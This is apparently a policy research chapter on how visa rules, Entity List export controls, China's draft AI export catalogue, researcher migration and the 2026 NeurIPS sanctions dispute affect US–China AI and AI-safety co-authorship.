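The direct estimates for computing are mixed. Flynn and colleagues wanted to examine AI separately but had too few AI researchers in their data, so they combined computing with engineering. Among researchers in China in these fields, those who had mainly cited American work published 5.7% fewer papers after 2016 than those who had mainly cited British work. The margin of error runs from about 12% fewer to roughly no change. Among researchers in the United States, ethnically Chinese engineers and computer scientists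 published more relative to their colleagues, while those in biomedicine and health published less.

Aghion and colleagues estimate effects by field and find the clearest losses in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering. They do not single out computer science, and their measure of papers in top journals would miss much AI research because the field's leading venues are conferences. Okamura makes the same point about databases that concentrate on journals.

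Wagner and Cai, who count only articles and reviews, find that the US–China share of computer science fell between 2020 and 2021, while China's joint work with Europe in the field increased. This suggests that the pandemic does not fully explain the decline in computer science.

Fear was at least as common in computing as elsewhere. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, engineering and computer science faculty were much more likely than other faculty to consider avoiding federal grants, and fear of conducting research accounted for the difference. Avoiding grants could affect joint papers differently in AI, because an AI researcher who can find company or foundation money might give up the grant and keep working with a Chinese partner, while a biologist who gives up federal money may have to close a laboratory.

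Any effect should appear earlier in AI than in fields that rely less on preprints. The number of joint US–China AI papers had almost stopped growing by 2021, which is consistent with a response to the events of 2018, but the pandemic could also explain the timing.

A moderate effect would be easy to miss in the AI counts. In the sample of Aghion and colleagues, papers with US co-authors fell by around 7% relative to the comparison group. If joint AI papers suffered the same loss, the 2021 count would have been about 11,300 without it, instead of 10,470, and the count would still have risen over the decade with it. For safety research, with perhaps 760 joint papers from 2019 to 2024, a 7% loss is fewer than 60 papers. The uncertainty in the 760 figure is many times larger than that, so an effect of this size would not be visible in the existing safety counts.

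## Visa limits and travel restrictions

Proclamation 10043, the main American visa limit aimed at Chinese researchers, has led to at most about 2,000 formal refusals a year in the published figures. That is too few to have changed the number of joint papers much so far. A larger change is that more young Chinese AI researchers now stay in China from the start. Visa policy is probably one reason, along with a much stronger Chinese AI industry.

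### Whom Proclamation 10043 bars

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) took effect on 1 June 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa for graduate study or research if they have a tie to any organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy. Under this strategy, China acquires foreign technology and diverts it to military use.

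A tie can be funding, employment, study or research. Funding counts only while it lasts, but past employment, study and research count indefinitely. The proclamation therefore bars someone who earned a bachelor's degree at a covered university in 2008 and has worked in Canada ever since.

Undergraduates, permanent residents and the spouses of Americans are exempt. Officials can also exempt anyone whose field would not contribute to the strategy, but the State Department has named AI as a field that would. A researcher who studies bias in hiring software might still argue for an exemption, but someone who studies attacks on image classifiers would have a harder time doing so.

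A consular officer has to settle roughly four questions:

1. Is the applicant a Chinese citizen who wants an F or J visa for graduate study or research?
2. Does the applicant have a tie to a covered organisation? The Secretary of State decides which organisations count, and the department has not published a list.
3. Is the applicant's field one that officials have exempted? The department has not published that list either.
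4. Does any other exemption apply?

If an officer decides that the proclamation applies, they refuse the visa under section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners. The State Department's manual requires a specific legal ground for every refusal. In unclear cases, officers can send the application to Washington for a security check, known as administrative processing. If the check continues past the start of term, the student can lose their place, just as they would after a refusal.

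Lawyers expect the unpublished list to include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Some students with grants from the government-run China Scholarship Council have also reported visa refusals.

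According to a State Department paper, more than 150 Chinese universities have credentials for classified military research, and Tsinghua and Peking University are among them. If the department treated all of these as covered, the proclamation would bar graduates of the Chinese universities most active in safety research. Judging by the number of refusals, the department appears to use a narrower list.

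### Refusals and revocations

| Period | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| June to 8 September 2020 | More than 1,000 | Visas revoked under the proclamation |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 1,964 | Visas refused under the proclamation |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 1,102 | Temporary visas refused under all presidential entry bans |

The first figure comes from a State Department spokeswoman quoted in The Express Tribune, and the other two come from the department's annual statistics. The department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for 2024 does not separate refusals under Proclamation 10043 from those under other bans, so the proclamation accounted for at most 1,102 refusals that year. Formal refusals under it therefore fell by at least 44% from 2021. Officers may have become more lenient, or graduates of covered universities may have stopped applying.

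Boston University's notice *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021, updated August 2024) is consistent with a narrow rule. Many of the university's Chinese students were still getting visas, while a few graduate students reported refusals under the proclamation. Border officers had also questioned some students who already held visas.

The proclamation can explain only a small part of the fall in Chinese enrolment. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25, a loss of about 107,000. If officers had refused 2,000 people in each of those five years, and all of them would otherwise still have been enrolled, refusals would account for 10,000 students, less than a tenth of the loss. The proclamation also deterred some people from applying, but the enrolment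 figures include undergraduates, whom it exempts, and the pandemic kept many students away.

CSET estimated that the proclamation could block 9–15% of Chinese graduate students who sought visas, but this was a forecast and doesn't show how many it did block. The figure of 5,760 missing doctoral students in the study by Flynn and colleagues doesn't show this either, because the study's data end in 2019, before the proclamation.

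Researchers could measure the proclamation's effect by comparing graduates of the seven defence universities with graduates of similar Chinese universities that have no military role, before and after June 2020. The pandemic affected both groups, so much of its effect would cancel out. The comparison would not separate the effect of the proclamation from that of export controls, since several of the seven are also on the Entity List.

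### US policy in 2025 and 2026

As a senator in 2018, Marco Rubio asked the FBI director about the risks posed by Chinese students, particularly in advanced science and mathematics programmes, according to the American Institute of Physics. In late May 2025, as Secretary of State, he halted the scheduling of new visa interviews for all international students. A day later he announced that the State Department would revoke Chinese students' visas, as Fortune (2025) reported.

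The announcement was potentially much broader than the proclamation because it mentioned students in "critical fields" and students with Communist Party connections, whichever university they came from. It stopped short of the ban on all Chinese students that White House aide Stephen Miller advocated in 2018, according to the public radio station WUTC (2025).

President Trump soon softened the policy. In June 2025, after trade talks with China, he said Chinese students would remain welcome, and the State Department resumed interviews with closer checks of applicants' social media. In August he spoke of letting in 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department has revoked thousands of student visas, but that total includes students from other countries, so it doesn't show how far officials carried out the May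 announcement.

Proclamation 10043 stayed in place throughout. It has no end date, and the Biden administration also enforced it. In November 2026, Damien Ma of Carnegie China, a research centre of the Carnegie Endowment, was still urging its repeal in the Washington Post, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Chinese researchers who want to stay after graduating often need an H-1B, a temporary work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for workers of any nationality. A federal judge blocked the fee, and an appeals court refused in July 2026 to lift the block (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). That September, the administration renewed the blocked fee, according to Anderson (2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against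 H-1B Visa Holders*).

In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) had also proposed a charge of $103,265 on every petition subject to the annual cap on H-1B visas. Universities are exempt from the cap, so the charge would mostly affect companies.

A large company could respond to visa limits by employing a Chinese researcher at a laboratory in China. If that researcher wrote a paper with the company's American staff, it would appear in databases as a US–China collaboration. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, since it has laboratories in China and has co-authored at least 92 widely read papers with Chinese organisations since 2018, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

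### China's limits, and travel in both directions

China also limited entry from March 2020 and reopened its borders only in 2023. In late 2025, daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic number, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Few Americans now build ties in China as students. The number of American students there fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, according to Chen, and most of those who remain are undergraduates on short programmes.

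Beijing has also discouraged some AI researchers from going abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The authorities did not ban such visits outright. The following month, news reports said that the AI company DeepSeek had stricter rules and was holding some employees' passports.

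These limits seem to affect companies more than universities. If so, they matter most for joint work on frontier models, where company researchers have knowledge and access that academics lack. They still allow some contact, since employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But commenting on a draft without traveling is easier than running a shared experiment on an unreleased model that way.

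Many Chinese researchers in the United States fear that officials won't let them back in if they travel abroad, The Star reports. A revoked visa does not by itself end a student's right to stay, but the student needs a new visa to return from abroad. The safest course is to skip conferences and workshops outside the country, including those that researchers from China could attend more easily than events in the United States.

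### How a refusal changes the number of joint papers

The PIE News describes a doctoral student who had worked on AI for transport in the United States since 2018. In her fifth year she visited her family in China, and officials then refused her a visa to return, citing the proclamation. She continued her doctorate remotely.

Her case may not produce a joint paper. She was still enrolled at an American university, and a student in that position would normally print its address, so a database would record American papers written from China. A student who instead enrolled at a Chinese university and kept working with the same supervisor would produce joint papers. The possibilities look like this:

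| Student's path | Papers during the doctorate | Papers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the visa, then takes a post in China | American | Joint, if the supervisor remains a partner |
| Gets the visa, then stays in the United States | American | American, or joint with new partners in China |
| Is refused and continues remotely at the US university | Usually American | Joint, if the student takes a post in China and the partnership lasts |
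| Is refused, enrols in China and keeps the US supervisor as a partner | Joint | Joint, if the partnership lasts |
| Is refused and loses contact | Chinese | Chinese |

The proclamation could raise the number of joint papers for several years and lower it afterwards. A student who received a visa in 2020 would typically have finished around 2025 or 2026. If that student then became a professor in Shanghai, joint papers with the old supervisor would only now be starting to appear. Refusing a student a visa in 2020 therefore removed almost no joint papers from the counts up to 2024, and might have added a few through remote work.

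Because of the same delay, there may be fewer potential partners in ten years than current numbers suggest. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at US universities, a number that has grown by about 10% a year since 2000. About half entered American academia after 2018, when the China Initiative began. But many of these recent hires must have arrived as doctoral students well before June 2020, so their number mostly reflects older visa policy. The sample also excludes professors who had already left, which makes the growth look steadier than it was.

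### Where leading AI researchers work

Two Carnegie studies of authors at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, seem to conflict. In the first, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 675 authors from a random sample of 175 papers at the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

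In the second, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, Ma and Binyi Yang looked at the 2025 conference. They traced the careers of more than 10,000 of its 25,677 authors. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares:

| Share of leading AI researchers working in | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
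| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |

Both results can be true because the first study follows the same people over time, while the second compares authors at two different conferences. China's share can rise even if no researchers leave the United States, as long as most new authors start their careers in China and stay there.

The 2026 study's own numbers suggest that this is mostly what happened. In 2022, 46% of authors had a first degree from China, and 57% of those worked in China. In 2025 the figures were 57% and 69%. Multiplying them gives the share of all authors who both started in China and work there:

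$$0.46 \times 0.57 \approx 26\% \qquad\qquad 0.57 \times 0.69 \approx 39\%$$

These researchers account for almost all of the Chinese share in both years. If the proportion staying in China had remained at 57%, that share would have been about 32% in 2025. So nearly half of the 13-point rise comes from the growing number of leading researchers who start in China. The rest comes from a larger proportion of them working there, and visa limits can have caused only some of that. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma describes both a push and a pull, with much of the pull coming from companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

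It is also possible to estimate how many Chinese-educated researchers still work in the United States. KrASIA reports that 38% of leading AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and the 2026 study puts the increase since then at four percentage points. Combined with the shares above, this gives:

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-educated authors working or studying in the United States | 56% | about 38% | about 25% |

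The 2019 figure comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the other two are my estimates. Much of the large drop probably came before the 2025 visa measures could have affected it, because an author with a doctorate who published in 2025 would usually have chosen where to study several years earlier.

The number of such researchers in the United States has not necessarily fallen, because NeurIPS grew from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025. American institutions had a smaller share of authors in 2025 than in 2019, but more than twice as many authors.

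Both studies have weaknesses. The first covers only 100 people, so its result is consistent with a true staying rate of anywhere from about 79% to 92%. It also assigns people to countries by where their institution is headquartered, so someone who moved from California to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed. Everyone in the sample had reached an American institution by 2019, before the proclamation, so their careers are weak evidence about people who applied later.

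The previous edition used a small random sample, while the second study's is far larger but not random. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the second study relies on career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission site. Ma and Yang could use only people with full histories, about 40% of the authors. If Chinese graduates fill in their histories more often than others, the study overstates China's share.

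The Carnegie sample may over-represent authors who started out in China. They make up 57% of that sample, but The Economist found that they were 51% of the 2025 authors, according to ifeng (凤凰网). Reweighting the Carnegie figures to 51% would put about 37% of authors in China and 35–36% in the United States. China's lead would shrink to about one or two points, but its share would still be about ten points higher than in 2022.

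The United States also still gains researchers overall. In the 2026 study's sample, 2,145 more researchers had moved to the United States than had left it, while China had a net loss of 1,729. But these totals include people who moved long ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since the 2010s. That figure covers people from all countries, so limits on Chinese students cannot be the only cause.

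The Hoover Institution (2026) examined 356 authors of DeepSeek's main papers and found that about 70% of those who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had also returned. This doesn't contradict the finding that most Chinese researchers stay in the United States, because a sample of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America. For the same reason, the 70% can't be compared with the ten in 100 who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

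Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers are known, 145 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. They have no former American supervisors or classmates to write with, so any joint paper would have to start from a new contact. Another 80 had held a position at an American institution, and most of them now work in China. They could still write with former colleagues in the United States if their employers and both governments allow it.

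## Entity listings of Chinese universities and AI laboratories

An American professor may legally write a paper with a researcher at a Chinese university that is on the Entity List. The listing restricts what the professor can send to that university, but the restrictions don't cover most of what goes into an openly published paper. American universities are often more cautious than the rules require, so listings probably discourage more joint work than they forbid. How much more is unclear, because the closest published estimates are of patents and software, not co-authorship.

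### What a listing forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Entity List, requires a licence for exports to listed organisations. For most of them, the requirement covers every item subject to American export rules, including an ordinary laptop that an unlisted Chinese university could receive without a licence. BIS usually presumes that it will refuse applications. Items include software and unpublished technical information as well as goods, so sending an email attachment can be an export.

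An Entity List listing doesn't stop Americans from meeting the organisation's staff, co-authoring papers with them or using their published models. The SDN List is much stricter because it bars nearly all business, including services, with the people and organisations on it.

BIS added Harbin Institute of Technology to the Entity List in 2020. A professor in California who studies attacks on image classifiers with a colleague there does not need a licence to discuss papers, download public code or exchange drafts, provided they use only published methods. The export rules do not cover published information, whoever receives it. They also treat a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when a researcher sends it to a co-author with the intention of making it public.

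The exemption for fundamental research matters when a professor sends a colleague at a listed university code that nobody outside the research group has seen. It covers technology and software that come out of research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided that the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no commercial or national-security limits on publication. Code that the group wrote for a paper and will release with it qualifies, but code that a company lent the group in confidence does not. Code that the group has decided to keep private does not qualify either, even if the paper describing it is public. This is easy to overlook because many machine-learning papers appear without their code. The simplest precaution is to post the code publicly first and let the colleague download it.

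Finally, the colleague needs computing power. The exemptions don't cover equipment, so the professor can't ship a server with advanced chips to Harbin without a licence. The rules are less clear for an account on the California cluster. BIS has traditionally treated remote computing as a service, which is not an export, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule should stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. One co-author's account on an American university cluster seems very different from either case, but the professor's university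 would now have to check whether the rule applies.

### Why university lawyers advise more caution

The research exemption depends on facts that lawyers can't easily verify: where each piece of code came from, whether the team will release it, and whether a sponsor can block publication. BIS can impose civil penalties even for unintentional violations, and wilful ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. A university gains little from any single paper, so its lawyers have good reason to advise against a project even if it is probably legal.

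The advice is stricter still when researchers hold two posts. In 2025, BIS listed Zhipu AI but not Tsinghua University, although the company grew out of a laboratory there. If a Tsinghua student who works part-time at Zhipu AI asks an American supervisor for private code, sending it to Tsinghua may be lawful, but not if the supervisor knows that it will end up at the company. A cautious lawyer might tell the supervisor to share nothing unpublished with anyone in the department.

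Legal work can also damage a reputation. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft Research Asia had written AI papers with researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Marco Rubio, then a senator, condemned the collaboration, although a listing does not forbid co-authorship. MIT ended a research agreement with the speech-recognition company iFlytek a few months after BIS listed it. The listing alone did not require this, since MIT could still have accepted the company's money for open research.

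In August 2026 the Pentagon asked 30 universities to audit all their work with organisations on its "1286 list", according to a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026). The list is separate from the Entity List and names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a research-security risk. Wagner and Cai report that many universities in both countries had already tightened their own limits on US–China work by early 2022.

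### The listings and the replies

| Date | Institutions | Commerce Department's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University | Risk of diversion to weapons programmes |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and other technology companies | Role in the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| June 2020 | Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University | Seeking American technology for missile and other military programmes |
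| December 2020 | Beijing Institute of Technology and two universities in Nanjing | Acquiring American items for the Chinese military |
| January 2025 | Zhipu AI and its subsidiaries | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes |

By the end of 2020 all seven of the Seven Sons of National Defence were on the Entity List. BIS accused the universities mainly of obtaining American goods for the military, but its later complaint against Zhipu AI concerned the company's AI research. The notices give only a sentence or two on each organisation and no public evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong the cases are. A committee of several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so listings are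 hard to reverse.

The institutions mostly denied the charges. Megvii said there were no grounds for its listing and that about 1% of its 2018 revenue came from Xinjiang. Zhipu AI said the decision had no factual basis and would not harm its business much. The Beijing Academy said it was shocked that the US government had listed a private non-profit research institute, and asked the government to withdraw the decision.

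Both Harbin universities lost access to MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations and simulations, within days of their listing in June 2020. AI researchers depend less on products like this because most of their standard tools, such as PyTorch, are public and therefore outside the export rules.

Zhipu AI matters more for safety research than the companies listed in 2019, which worked largely on face and speech recognition. It develops general-purpose models, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to set out how they would manage severe risks. American researchers can still download and test its open models, since the listing restricts exports to the company, not downloads from it.

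The research exemption covers only results that a team intends to publish, so it protects routine safety findings better than the most dangerous ones, which could be harder to report. If a team discovers that a prompt makes a model explain how to build a biological weapon, it should tell the developer privately and probably never publish the prompt. Whether such a prompt counts as controlled technology at all is debatable, and a lawyer might advise the team to ask BIS before contacting Zhipu AI.

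### The Beijing Academy after its listing

Before March 2025, the Beijing Academy was one of the main places in China where foreign and Chinese safety researchers met. It held a forum on AI safety and alignment at its annual conference in June 2023, and it helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024.

The listing did not end these contacts. Contributors to the first Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a conference held a month after the listing, included people affiliated with the academy. Two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, spoke at the academy's own conference in June 2025. Both work in Canada, so their presence is weak evidence of whether Americans stayed away. Speaking there about published work would not have required a licence anyway. A proper test would compare the full speaker lists from 2023 to 2026 by country,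 and separate those who travelled from those who appeared by video.

There is also no published count of the academy's joint papers before and after the listing. ETO's data on joint safety papers are complete only to 2023, two years before the listing. A count could be made from OpenAlex, but it would have to track researchers as well as the institution, because many people connected with the academy also hold posts at Peking University or Tsinghua and may have stopped naming the academy as an affiliation on their papers.

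Paper counts for a single institution may also be too small to show a real change. If the academy had 30 joint papers one year and 22 the next, a drop of that size or larger would occur by chance about one time in six even if nothing had changed.

### Estimating the effect on co-authorship

The closest estimate with a comparison group concerns patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare technologies affected by American restrictions with unaffected ones. American applications to China's patent office fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields relative to the unaffected fields. Applications from other foreign countries showed no comparable decline.

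This is good evidence that restrictions can reduce the flow of American technology into China, but weak evidence about universities. Companies decide where to seek patents partly by where they expect to sell, so a company that loses a market has less reason to apply for patents there. A professor's interest in working with a co-author in Harbin doesn't depend on sales.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often developers copied public software repositories related to language models to build on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per repository rose by 0.143 for China-linked repositories and 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls on computing power. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need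 less computing power, such as model compression.

Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations, since other things were happening in AI at the same time. But the results suggest that using open models is one way for joint safety research to continue under the listings, because neither side has to send the other anything private. They find that researchers in the two countries work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Their own paper has authors in Chicago, California and Beijing.

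Comparing a listed university's international co-authorship before and after its listing would mislead, because international co-authorship fell across China. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that papers with only Chinese authors rose from 77% of China's output in 2018 to about 82% in 2025, so the international share fell from 23% to about 18%. A university listed in 2020 could have lost a fifth of its international share over those years even if the listing had no effect.

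The Seven Sons offer a better comparison. BIS listed five of them in 2020, while Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical had been listed since 2001. The pandemic affected all seven, and Proclamation 10043 most likely did too. If American co-authorship fell more after 2020 at the five than at the other two, the new listings would be a plausible cause.

Seven universities are a very small sample for such a study. American lawyers may also have become warier of Beihang after 2018, when they started to pay more attention to Chinese military ties in general. That would narrow the gap between the two groups and make the effect of a listing look smaller than it was.

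### Majority-owned affiliates and the trade truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the restrictions to any organisation at least half owned by listed ones. Suppose a listed university owns 60% of an unlisted start-up. Under the rule, an American laboratory would need a licence to send the start-up private code of low sensitivity. Without the rule, it would need one only if it knew that the code would go on to the university. The rule also adds together the stakes of listed owners, so it would cover a start-up in which two listed universities each owned 25%.

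The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US–China trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China responded by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months.

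If the rule returns, it will probably affect joint papers with companies more than those with universities. University lawyers would also have to check who owns a Chinese start-up, which can be hard to trace. A research group planning a year-long project has to consider this now, although the rule may never return.

New listings have also become part of the trade talks. BIS added 23 more Chinese organisations in September 2025, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department held off listing more than 100 Chinese companies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心. Negotiations that have little to do with research therefore partly determine which institutions an American can easily work with.

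### China's export controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, which would restrict what Chinese researchers can send abroad. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the US and Chinese governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents.

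The catalogue has two parts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that nobody may export technologies in the first part under any circumstances, while those in the second are subject to restrictions under other laws. Unlike the Entity List, the catalogue lists technologies regardless of who would receive them, so whether a technology is listed does not depend on the American partner's university.

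The ministry's explanation, which Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report in detail, implies the following for a joint safety project:

| What the Chinese partner shares | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Code, models or methods that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Use of a restricted model through a website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
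| A restricted model that the developer wants to release openly | Automatic licence |
| A restricted, unreleased model for the American partner to run | Licence, possibly automatic if it counts as joint research using foreign resources |
| AI methods for generating and altering malicious code | Banned, unless already public |

Some safety research requires only using a model, not receiving a copy of it. A team can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers by sending it questions over the internet. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need the model itself. The draft would therefore not require a licence for much joint testing of restricted Chinese models, but it would require one for joint interpretability work on an unreleased one.

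Joint research on cyberattacks is the most exposed to the draft controls. The draft would ban malicious-code methods and restrict AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities, and a test of whether a model can carry out an attack may need both. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Few Americans were likely to get access to those technologies even without a ban.

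For unpublished work, the Chinese draft as written is stricter than the American exemption. American rules let researchers share code with a co-author if they intend to publish it, while the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public. A Chinese team would therefore need a licence to send restricted code to its American partner six months before the paper appears, even though the same code would be exempt once published. Automatic licensing might make this a formality. But a Chinese university's lawyers could respond to an unclear rule as American ones do, by advising researchers to wait until publication.

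Public comment on the draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports closed on 15 November, but a temporary registration requirement already applies. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires exporters to register the recipient's details and the intended use before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. This includes exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. The announcement doesn't specify whether emailing unpublished code to a co-author abroad counts as licensing it for use there.

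According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax took a week or less to complete the registration required to release models openly and license them overseas. This speed suggests that open releases will continue, at least from large companies with staff to handle the forms. A university group that wants to share an unreleased model with one American laboratory has less administrative help, and officials have not yet said whether they would treat its request the same way.

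## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

For four days in March 2026, NeurIPS had a rule that would have shut out Huawei and other Chinese companies under American sanctions, and probably their co-authors. The organisers withdrew it almost six weeks before papers were due, so it never blocked a joint paper, but the Chinese boycott it provoked continued after the withdrawal.

### From the handbook to the apology

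On 23 March, the NeurIPS Foundation, a California non-profit, published the handbook for its 2026 conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, quotes the original wording. The foundation wrote that American law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it therefore couldn't accept those institutions' papers. The handbook linked to a search tool from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) that covers several lists with very different legal effects.

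The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS and to stop reviewing for it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organisers promptly corrected the rule, according to Guangming Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Many Chinese universities use that list when assessing researchers.

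By the next day, some researchers had turned down volunteer work for the conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles, and Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, also refused to review. NeurIPS posted a vague first reply on X that day, without an explicit apology.

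On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST said it would also stop recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its project funding. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS apologised soon after CAST's announcement and limited the rule to the SDN List.

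The boycott's role in the reversal is unclear. NeurIPS (2026) blames a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and says it never intended to restrict participation more than the law required. That is plausible, because Baptista reports that the conference's earlier restrictions had covered only the SDN List. But the full apology came only after two large Chinese bodies had called for a boycott, and NeurIPS needs Chinese researchers, who probably made up many of its more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025.

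The blog analysis attributes 12–15% of accepted papers to mainland institutions. This looks too low, since The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers at the 2025 conference. If the estimate is too low, NeurIPS would have lost a larger share of its papers in a full boycott.

### Which lists reach peer review

The first version of the rule treated several kinds of restriction as if they were one:

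| List | What it restricts | Chinese examples | First wording | Rule now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings, including services | About 873 organisations | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list (Treasury) | Trading in the companies' securities | Huawei, SMIC | Excluded | Accepted |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports | Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | Unclear | Accepted |

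The figure of 873 comes from *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). An organisation can be on more than one list, as Huawei is on the second and third. It is illegal for Americans to trade shares in a company on the second list, but that listing does not affect whether they can review its papers.

The Wire China also names SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies that the first wording would have affected. A summary attached to the Caixin article puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC on the SDN List. This appears to be a mistake, because the reversal would not have helped companies on that list, and the blog analysis places Huawei and SMIC on the securities list instead.

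The rule's effect on universities is less clear. News reports often described Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang as sanctioned, but the Commerce Department lists them, and the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that should not have found universities listed only by Commerce. The same would apply to Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which matter more for safety research. However, the handbook also referred to "trade restrictions", so an author at any of these places had good reason to worry. According to Caixin's summary, no Chinese university was publicly on the SDN List in late March, which suggests that the current rule excludes none of them by name.

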